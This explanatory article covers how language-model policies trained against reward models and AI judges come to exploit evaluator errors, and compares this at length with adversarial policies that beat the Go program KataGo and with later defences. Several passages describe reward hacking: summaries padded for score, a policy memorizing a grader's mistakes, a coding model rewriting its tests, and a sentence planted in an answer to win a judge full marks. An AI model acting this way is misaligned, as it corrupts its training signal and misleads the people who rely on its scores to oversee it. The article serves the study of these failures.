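# Policies trained against reward models and AI judges as adversarial exploiters

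## What does it mean for a policy to exploit a learned evaluator?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to make it useful, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An ordinary program can score arithmetic or code that must pass tests. But most of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way, because nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful letter. Developers therefore use a second model to score these outputs, and its scores are sometimes wrong.

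In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is any rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here, the policy is the model being trained, and its actions are its outputs. The *evaluator* is the model that supplies the training signal. Loosely put, a policy exploits its evaluator when the policy's score rises because of the evaluator's mistakes rather than better outputs.

### The training loop

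For example, a policy being trained to summarize news articles first samples several summaries of one article. The evaluator reads the article and each summary and gives each summary a score. An update then changes the policy's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, reduces that update to the direction in parameter space that makes a given output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. The summary becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The updated policy then writes new summaries and the loop repeats, often over thousands or millions of batches.

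During this stage of the loop, the policy gets no examples of good summaries, so whatever it learns about quality comes through the score. Training can use the score only to select among outputs that the policy already produces with some probability. An evaluator might give top marks to a page of gibberish, but if the policy never writes that page, the error has no effect on training.

### Reward models and AI judges

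One of the two main kinds of evaluator is the *reward model*, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it returns a single number instead of a next word. People choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and developers train the model on these comparisons until the chosen output tends to score higher. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one output to the other. If the chosen output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the implied probability that people prefer the chosen one is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training raises this probability across the whole set of comparisons. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure constrains only the differences between scores, so a score of 2 has no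 meaning on its own.

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or further trained to grade outputs. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that tells the judge to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore their length. For reinforcement learning, the verdict must be converted into a number. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a scheme in which a judge receives one criterion from a list, such as "names the main event", and answers true or false. If that criterion has a weight of 3, a summary scores 3 when the judge answers true and 0 otherwise.

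A judge may grade answers with or without a reference answer. Having one makes the task easier, because the judge only has to compare two answers instead of relying on its own knowledge of the fact. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used both kinds of judge to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reference-free judges received the question and the proposed answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold on that probability determined whether the answer was accepted. At a threshold of one half, one of these judges accepted 70–80% of the answers that the models gave before training, many of them wrong.

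### Proxy reward and gold reward

The evaluator's score is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *gold reward*, a better measure of quality such as the verdict of careful human readers. Because human verdicts are expensive, researchers often use a stronger model's verdicts instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They could then measure both rewards at any stage of optimization. They acknowledge that a synthetic gold standard cannot capture any difference between the labels people give and what people want.

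Suppose now that the summaries grow longer as training goes on. The figures below are invented.

| Stage of training | Average length | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 words | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Early | 90 words | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 150 words | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Late | 300 words | 2.3 | 0.2 |

At first the extra words add facts that the short summaries left out. Later they are padding, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward drops. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls; in the table it begins around the middle row. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized summarizer may earn a very high proxy reward even on new articles, because it has learned to increase that reward rather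 than the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues describe one way a reward model could come to favour padding. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that length means quality and keeps applying that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. They also report that, in other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

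### Measures and methods of optimization

Whether a policy reaches such outputs depends partly on how far training moves it. Researchers usually measure this change with the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero for an unchanged policy. If a policy initially wrote short and long summaries equally often and now writes long ones 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

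Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity, called the *KL penalty*, from the reward. The policy then benefits from a higher score only if the increase exceeds the added penalty. Lambert derives the policy that best balances the two: it multiplies each output's starting probability by e raised to the power score/β, where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose long summaries score 1.5 and short ones 1.0, and the starting policy again writes each equally often. The best policy writes long summaries 73% of the time when β is 0.5, and more than 99% when β is 0.1. The calculation ignores whether long summaries deserve the extra half point, so the penalty limits deserved and undeserved gains alike. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty affected gold reward much as stopping training early would, though they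 warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is *best-of-n*, which requires no training. The policy draws n outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If four summaries score 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.5, the system keeps the third. Like training, this shifts the distribution of outputs. Gao and colleagues compute the divergence from the starting policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because best-of-n only selects among outputs that the starting policy itself produces.

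Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the update weights each output by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a judge accepts one of four answers, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The accepted answer receives a weight of +1.73 and each rejected answer receives −0.58. If the judge accepts all four, every difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts the share of groups with identical scores when it compares judges as training signals.

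The policy can exploit an evaluator's errors only when they separate one output in a group from another. Overrating every output equally gives it nothing to exploit. Errors have the largest effect when they are rare. A single acceptance in a group of sixteen carries a weight of +3.87, more than twice its weight in a group of four, whether the accepted answer is right or wrong.

### Exploitation and its neighbours

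A policy exploits an evaluator when optimization shifts it towards outputs that the evaluator scores highly but that have low gold reward. The policy doesn't need to intend this or contain a model of the evaluator. For example, a summarizer exploits its evaluator if many small updates lead it to pad its summaries because padding raises its score but not the gold reward.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) define a related formal concept, *hackability*, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. Two reward functions are hackable with respect to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite order. The middle and late summarizers in the table are such a pair, since the proxy scores the late one higher and the gold reward scores the middle one higher. Hackability is a weak condition because it only requires that such a pair exist in the set. It leaves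 open whether any realistic amount of sampling and training would take a policy from the better member of the pair to the worse.

Exploitation is easy to confuse with random noise in the scores. Suppose the evaluator's score is a summary's true quality plus a random amount. Selecting for high scores then favours summaries that got lucky, so their quality tends to fall short of their scores. Gao and colleagues calculate this shortfall for the case where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the two vary equally, a score 2 points above average predicts a quality only 1 point above average. Harder selection therefore still produces better summaries on average. Noise of this kind cannot explain a gold reward that falls.

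Errors can also be arbitrary without being random. To isolate this case, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash of the question and answer, in effect an arbitrary but fixed number, fell within a set 35% of values. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorized the grader's mistakes on individual questions, which did not help it on new ones. When a grader instead rewarded long answers, in all 8 runs the policy gave long answers to new questions too. Both policies exploited grader errors, but only the error with a pattern the policy could learn led to general behaviour.

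Real improvement can look like exploitation, because the proxy reward rises in both cases and the style of the output may change in the same way. In one of Yue and Vance's settings, a model trained with a particular judge began to answer in full sentences, twice as long as before. Although the extra length might suggest padding, the model now correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong, according to a standard independent of that judge. Neither longer answers nor a rising proxy score is enough to show exploitation, so gold reward has to be measured separately.

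A policy that tampers changes what reaches the evaluator or what happens to its verdict, so the evaluator itself may be faultless. For example, a coding model may rewrite the tests that its program has to pass, or alter the timer that measures its speed. This differs from exploitation, where the output arrives by the normal route and the evaluator misjudges it. People call both tampering and the padded summary "reward hacking", but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains why they need different repairs. Preventing the padding requires revising what earns reward, while preventing tampering requires closing a hole in the environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also lists the exploitation of learned rewards separately from the manipulation of test suites and execution environments.

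*AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary fuzzy, and some cases are close to it. For example, an answer might contain a sentence that induces an AI judge to award full marks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups such manipulation with the exploitation of judges' blind spots. This seems right, because the sentence is part of an ordinary output and a better judge would have marked that output down.

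### The comparison with Go

This kind of exploitation has a precedent in the board game Go. Researchers trained programs solely to beat one fixed opponent, a program of superhuman strength called the *victim*. These *adversarial policies* were otherwise weak players, but they learned to win by reaching positions that the victim misjudged. The victim was a learned model with errors that ordinary opponents rarely encountered. The adversarial policies played only legal moves and were rewarded for winning.

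A language model trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed evaluator may resemble an adversary trained against a fixed Go program. It also optimizes against a learned model, often one that stays fixed for the whole run, and it also uses legitimate means, since all it does is write. If the resemblance is more than superficial, a more capable evaluator would by itself be poor protection, because the Go program lost despite being by far the better player.

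## How did weak adversaries beat superhuman Go programs?

Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained the first adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. The robots were less capable than people, and in such contests an adversary can often win just by causing its victim to move slightly differently. The robots may therefore have lost only because they weren't very good yet. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and a far better player than any human.

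### Measuring how beatable an agent is

The standard measure of an agent's weakness is its *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent gains over the value of the game. The value of the game is the average result under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, that value is zero. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so it gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. No other strategy does better against this agent, so its exploitability is 0.25.

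Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the best opponent for a given program. But the program's exploitability is at least as large as the gain of any opponent that beats it. Two perfect players who alternate colours each win half the games, so if an adversary wins 97%, the program's exploitability would be at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

Timbers and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimated a fixed agent's exploitability by training a new agent against it and measuring how often the new agent won, a method they call *approximate best response*. They tested it on a private replica of AlphaZero, whose self-play method most later Go programs follow. The trained opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without looking ahead, and 65% when the replica used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that with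 this much search the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. This left some doubt about whether the method would work against a clearly superhuman program.

### Training the adversary

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

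KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before it moves. Without search, the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

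The attackers kept this victim frozen. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. During a game it could only make legal moves. Lan and colleagues (2022) had used an easier method, making KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who can dictate an opponent's moves could simply make it resign.

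Wang and colleagues trained the adversary through *victim-play* instead of ordinary self-play, which would have taught it to play well in general. In victim-play, the adversary plays all its training games against the victim, here KataGo, and learns only from its own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have started to imitate KataGo.

The attackers also changed the search. A self-play program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, which is true when the opponent is a copy. Suppose a move wins if the opponent answers with a certain blunder and loses otherwise. If the adversary's network gives that blunder a probability of 5% but KataGo's network gives it 90%, a search using only the adversary's network would rate the move nearly worthless, even though it is excellent against KataGo. The modified search therefore uses the victim's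 network to predict the victim's replies. The attackers trained with the version that needs the least computation, which assumes that the victim plays straight from its network without searching. A more exact version simulates the victim's search too, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's search budget.

The attackers started the adversary's network from random weights because they had no access to KataGo's weights and wanted the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong player. But a random player loses nearly every game to KataGo, so its results give almost no information about which of its moves were better. The attackers took one remedy from KataGo's own training, in which the network also learns to predict other facts about the game, such as which player will own each point of the board, and it can learn these even from lost games.

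The other remedy was to train the adversary against increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish versions of the program from its whole training history, and the adversary started against an early one. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, the attackers moved it on to a stronger version. Once it had passed the threshold against the strongest version, they began to raise that version's search budget. The versions did not all share the same weakness. An attack that beat the final network also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did poorly against an earlier, weaker one.

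### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues trained it for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered in the area that KataGo controlled, and got KataGo to pass. It then passed as well, which ended the game. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were lost and award the area to KataGo. But under the rules for computer play, an empty region counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

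KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games, but some Go players objected, with some justification, that the losses came from a quirk of those rules and were not real defeats. The weakness was also easy to exploit. A simple hard-coded strategy won almost half its games as white against the same network. The attackers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only once passing could no longer affect the result, and the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

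The team started the training again with the patched program as the victim, and at first it seemed to make no progress. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, later recalled that the team doubted the method could beat the improved KataGo and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because some of their processors were idle anyway, and a few days later the adversary's win rate suddenly rose. If they had needed the processors for something else, they might have concluded that one small patch had made KataGo safe.

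The resulting *cyclic adversary* leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often does not fall until one move before the capture, when it is far too late to save the group. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

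| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Because only 50 games were played at that setting, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Giving the adversary more search did not help it. It did best with between 128 and 600 visits, so its success does not seem to come from looking further ahead than KataGo.

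David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network learned a way of counting a group's liberties that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. He also thinks self-play rarely produces such loops, which would leave the network few chances to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a specific fault inside the network. They compared a loop with a position that differed by one stone, which broke the loop. The network processed the two positions similarly up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently.

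### Strong against one opponent

The attackers put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, and even novices could beat it. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. This circular pattern, also found in rock-paper-scissors, is called *non-transitivity*. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) had argued that it fades in games like Go as players get better, so that among very strong players the better one wins. If so, a player that amateurs can beat should rarely have beaten a program as strong as KataGo.

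Wang and colleagues treat non-transitivity as the sign that an adversary is exploiting a specific weakness. Winning alone would not show this, because a new program might beat KataGo by being better at Go. They also track training compute, since anyone could "attack" KataGo by training a copy of it for longer.

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which is about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo but still a large amount. An early version of KataGo had needed only 513 GPU-days to overtake ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. With the compute used for the adversary, someone using KataGo's methods could therefore have trained a superhuman player from scratch about four times. Much of that compute went to training against stronger victims late in the curriculum. An early version of the adversary beat KataGo playing without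 search after 164 GPU-days, before it had discovered the cyclic attack.

### Other programs and human players

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness to the ring. Wang and colleagues played the same adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often failed to predict its opponents' moves. A player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs.

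People were better than the adversary at using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring himself. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won when the bot started with nine extra stones on the board, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

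A 2026 match suggests how much this knowledge helps. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July with a two-stone handicap, after studying the program for months. He kept to calm territorial play in the deciding game, and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms. Pelrine, an amateur, had instead given KataGo nine stones. The comparison isn't exact, since KataGo had improved in the meantime and had trained specifically against the ring. Still, ordinary skill could not plausibly explain how an amateur did so well.

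### Defence by example

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This was enough to stop the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. The retrained adversary still used a ring, with slight changes, and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

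In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) asked whether a more determined effort to defend Go programs could succeed. Go seemed a favourable place to try because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, the program is far stronger than any human, and the weakness is simple enough that people can explain to a novice how to avoid it.

In the first tests, later KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much training on hand-made positions, never lost to the original adversary. But training the adversary further, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defended program, raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%. Results varied with the network and the amount of search. One cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against a December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, but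 another adversary still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use rings. Their "gift" adversary, trained with 6% of its victim's compute, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits they set as the threshold for superhuman play. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, but Wu found that its outputs in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule he set. He guesses that the network learned to disregard the rule because it so rarely matters. The mistake is only two or three moves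 ahead, so a deeper search finds it more easily than the danger to a ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks somebody has already thought of, so Tseng and colleagues' second defence generated new attacks automatically. They trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. During the victim's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill.

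The victim learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games when given a little search, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which was trained for longer than the others, won 42% of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, despite having used 26% as much compute as that victim.

As a stricter test, Tseng and colleagues used an attacker from outside the contest. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered the ring, and trained it against the final victim alone. It discovered its own long ring, with many stones left open to immediate capture, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's compute. After 500 GPU-days it was already winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, faster progress than the original adversary had made against the original KataGo.

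People find all these rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The rings differ in size, position and contents, and the victims did not learn a general rule for every variant. Wu points out that these details combine into an enormous number of cases. He thinks an adversary will find one or two of them more or less by chance and then settle on those, because it gains nothing by searching further once it wins. Nine rounds may therefore have exposed the victim to only a small part of the problem.

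If so, a defender needs a wider variety of attacks, and training a separate adversary for each is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. Its quality-diversity search collects many different solutions rather than refining a single best one.

### What became harder for attackers

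The nine rounds did make the victim harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits the outside attacker won only 4% of its games, and it stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days. A second new adversary stalled in the same way. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at higher search budgets. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, describes new attacks as harder to find than attacks on an undefended program.

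However, an attacker that stops improving is weak evidence that its victim is safe. The ninth adversary, trained with far more compute, won 42% of its games against the same victim with sixteen times as much search. The original project also nearly ended when its attacker's progress plateaued, shortly before the ring attack appeared.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on which compute is counted. The attackers' shares of 5% and 26% are measured against all the compute that went into the defended program. Within the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A defender who knows the attack can therefore respond with relatively little compute, while an attacker needs a lot to find the next one. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute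 to be practical. Tseng and colleagues are less hopeful about the methods they tried, and think the balance favours attackers. Both views fit the results so far, because nobody has shown how many rounds it would take before attackers could no longer find new attacks.

### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced the convolutional network, a possible cause of the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs most likely all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Such a network might evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days and estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768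 visits.

The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. The program misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because a program trained only against its equal has little incentive to explore strange positions.

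The design of the network may still affect how often the attack succeeds. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the resulting player is stronger and loses to the cyclic adversary significantly less often. According to Tseng and colleagues, that hybrid remained vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

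KataGo is now making a similar change. In July 2026 the project published its first official release to support transformers and announced that its main training run would switch to them. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that the switch alone will remove the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer might.

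## How closely does training against a reward model resemble attacking a game AI?

Some of the researchers who beat KataGo worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. They chose a superhuman Go program because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other learned models had similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI applied this reasoning to the models that developers use to train other models.

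### The argument from helper models

The essay distinguishes a *main system*, which people will eventually use, from the *helpers* that developers use to train or check it. Reward models and AI judges are both helpers. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most plans for making AI systems behave as people want rely on helpers.
2. Learned models, helpers included, are exploitable by default.
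3. When a helper supplies the training signal, training rewards the main system for whatever the helper scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.
4. Training will therefore tend to make the main system exploit its helper.

Training against a reward model obviously relies on a helper and rewards mistaken high scores along with deserved ones. The claim that learned models are exploitable by default needs evidence, and much of FAR.AI's evidence comes from image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. When FAR.AI wrote, the best classifier correctly labelled 91.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set. DensePure, a leading defence, could guarantee the correct label for 77.8% of pictures against very small changes. Against changes three times as large, which people still could not see, it could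 do so for only 54.6%, less than the 62% that AlexNet labelled correctly in 2012 on unaltered pictures. FAR.AI knew of no learned system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

These attacks show that errors exist and that a determined attacker can find them, but training may be much worse at finding them. The usual attacks on classifiers work backwards through the network to calculate which change will mislead it most, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning normally gets only a score for each output. The conclusion therefore also assumes that ordinary training can find the helper's errors.

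FAR.AI rates the main system's ability to exploit a helper separately from its incentive to do so. Ability depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on how much the main system can learn about the helper, from a rough idea of its methods to full access to its weights. Incentive depends mainly on whether training optimizes the helper's output. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, FAR.AI rates the ability as medium, the incentive as high and the overall risk as high.

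In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce human demonstrations. The ability is again medium, but the incentive is low and the risk is low to medium. Training rewards the model only for matching the demonstrations, so the closest thing to exploitation is overfitting to them. However, such a model cannot do much better than the people it imitates.

These ratings are FAR.AI's own judgements and are not based on an experiment. FAR.AI attributes the whole difference between the two methods to incentive. The word is slightly misleading, because a high incentive here means only that training rewards exploitation, whatever the model's own aims.

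A successful exploit may also do little harm. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that awards 1 point for arriving and deducts 10 for a crash. It also mistakenly awards 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. The car might waste its passengers' time by circling, but the penalty would still discourage it from crashing.

### Matching the two cases

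The argument makes a reward model the counterpart of the frozen Go program. The table sets the two cases side by side.

| | Attack on KataGo | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Victim: a frozen copy of KataGo | Evaluator: a reward model, often frozen for the whole run |
| What earns reward | Winning under the rules of the game | A high score from the reward model |
| Queries | The victim network's output for any position, but not its weights | The score of each output the policy writes |
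| Starting point | Random weights | A model that already writes competently |
| Attempts | Complete games, for as long as the attackers pay for computing | Several outputs per prompt, over thousands or millions of batches |
| Who notices an exploit | Anyone who sees that a weak player has won | Only someone who measures gold reward separately |

The most important difference is what earns reward. The Go adversary was rewarded according to the rules of the game, and KataGo's errors could not change how the game was scored. KataGo might estimate a 99% chance of winning while its ring was in danger, but the adversary gained nothing from this mistake until it captured the ring. A language policy's reward is the evaluator's judgement, so an overrated output earns extra reward immediately, which makes a reward model easier to exploit than a Go program in this respect.

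A reward model's score can also lead the policy towards an exploit in small steps. One needless sentence might raise a summary's score slightly and a second might raise it again, so training can strengthen the habit long before it becomes extreme. The Go adversary got no reward for a half-finished ring, which may be why its training seemed to stall before its win rate suddenly rose. An AI judge that only accepts or rejects answers is more like Go in this respect, because a wrong answer that is nearly accepted gets the same zero reward as one that is nowhere close.

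When a policy exploits the score directly, the exploit is harder for people to see. If a player that amateurs can beat defeats KataGo, KataGo clearly has a flaw. In language model training, a rising score can also mean that the policy is improving. The nearest equivalent of the amateurs is an independent evaluator that gives the exploit a low score, but that evaluator may make its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, even though human judgment was supposed to be the better measure.

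### Two ways to raise the score

Training against a reward model differs from attacking KataGo because it isn't zero-sum. In Go, any gain for the adversary is a loss for KataGo, but a policy can raise its score by writing better summaries, and early in training the proxy and gold rewards usually rise together. This makes early exploitation less likely, since training will mostly produce better writing as long as that is the easiest way to a higher score.

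However, the Go adversary could also have won by playing better Go than KataGo. That was extremely difficult against a superhuman program, so finding a specific weakness was easier. Raising a language policy's score through better writing also gets harder as its outputs approach the best it can write or the best its evaluator can recognize. From then on, most of the remaining ways to raise the score involve the evaluator's errors. If this is right, the comparison with Go fits late training much better than early training, and it fits sooner when the policy starts out good at the task.

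The zero-sum nature of Go also made KataGo a harder target, because a Go program's main job is to withstand an opponent trying to beat it. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train the program to resist them. A reward model typically learns from comparisons between outputs that nobody wrote to fool it, and it has no search like KataGo's to check its initial evaluation. The Go results therefore suggest that a reward model has more easy errors left to find than KataGo did.

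### Starting from competent behaviour

The Go adversary started from random weights, but a language policy can already write competently when training begins. Its outputs are often similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The policy is therefore less likely to find something as strange as the ring by chance.

On the other hand, starting with a competent writer avoids the Go attackers' biggest problem, which was that a random player learns almost nothing from its constant losses. A competent writer's outputs vary in quality from the first batch, and the reward model gives many of them different scores. The writer can also exploit errors in the reward model that a random program couldn't, such as a preference for confident prose. Starting with a competent writer makes bizarre exploits less likely, but it probably makes exploits that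 resemble good writing easier to find.

The Go attack had no equivalent of the KL penalty. If the attackers had penalized their adversary for departing from normal play, it might never have learned to build rings. FAR.AI considers the KL penalty necessary in practice because reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, even when developers periodically retrain them on new outputs.

Lambert's formula for the best policy under a penalty of weight β shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose an exploit has starting probability p and scores Δ points more than every other output. It will make up more than half of the best policy's outputs when

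Δ > β ln((1 − p)/p).

With β = 0.1, an exploit that starts at one output in a thousand needs an advantage of 0.69 points, and an exploit that starts at one in a million needs 1.38 points. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer only doubles the advantage it needs, so the penalty does not reliably suppress a rare output that the evaluator badly overrates.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, and that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing the divergence. The KL penalty weakens the comparison with Go, but how much depends on β and the size of the evaluator's errors.

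### Searching a much larger space

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10¹⁴¹⁰ different outputs that are 300 tokens long. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because an output is more like a whole game than a single position. Still, an evaluator trained on 100,000 comparisons has been trained on almost none of the outputs a policy could write.

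A larger output space leaves more room for evaluator errors, but it doesn't make any particular error easier to find. Nearly all of the possible outputs are gibberish that a competent policy will practically never produce. The size of the space is therefore much stronger evidence for FAR.AI's claim that evaluators have exploitable errors than for the claim that training will find them.

The Go adversary also had a better search method, because it could predict KataGo's replies. Updates in language model training don't predict what the evaluator will do and only respond to outputs the policy has already written. This counts against the analogy, because an attacker that can predict its victim relies less on chance to find exploits.

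But predicting the victim mattered in Go because the victim moves too, and a trap that takes dozens of moves works only if KataGo keeps playing into it. A reward model only returns one score for each output, so the policy has no replies to anticipate. The earlier adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained against simulated robots also did without search that predicts the victim's moves. Lacking that search should slow a language policy less than it would have slowed the Go adversary.

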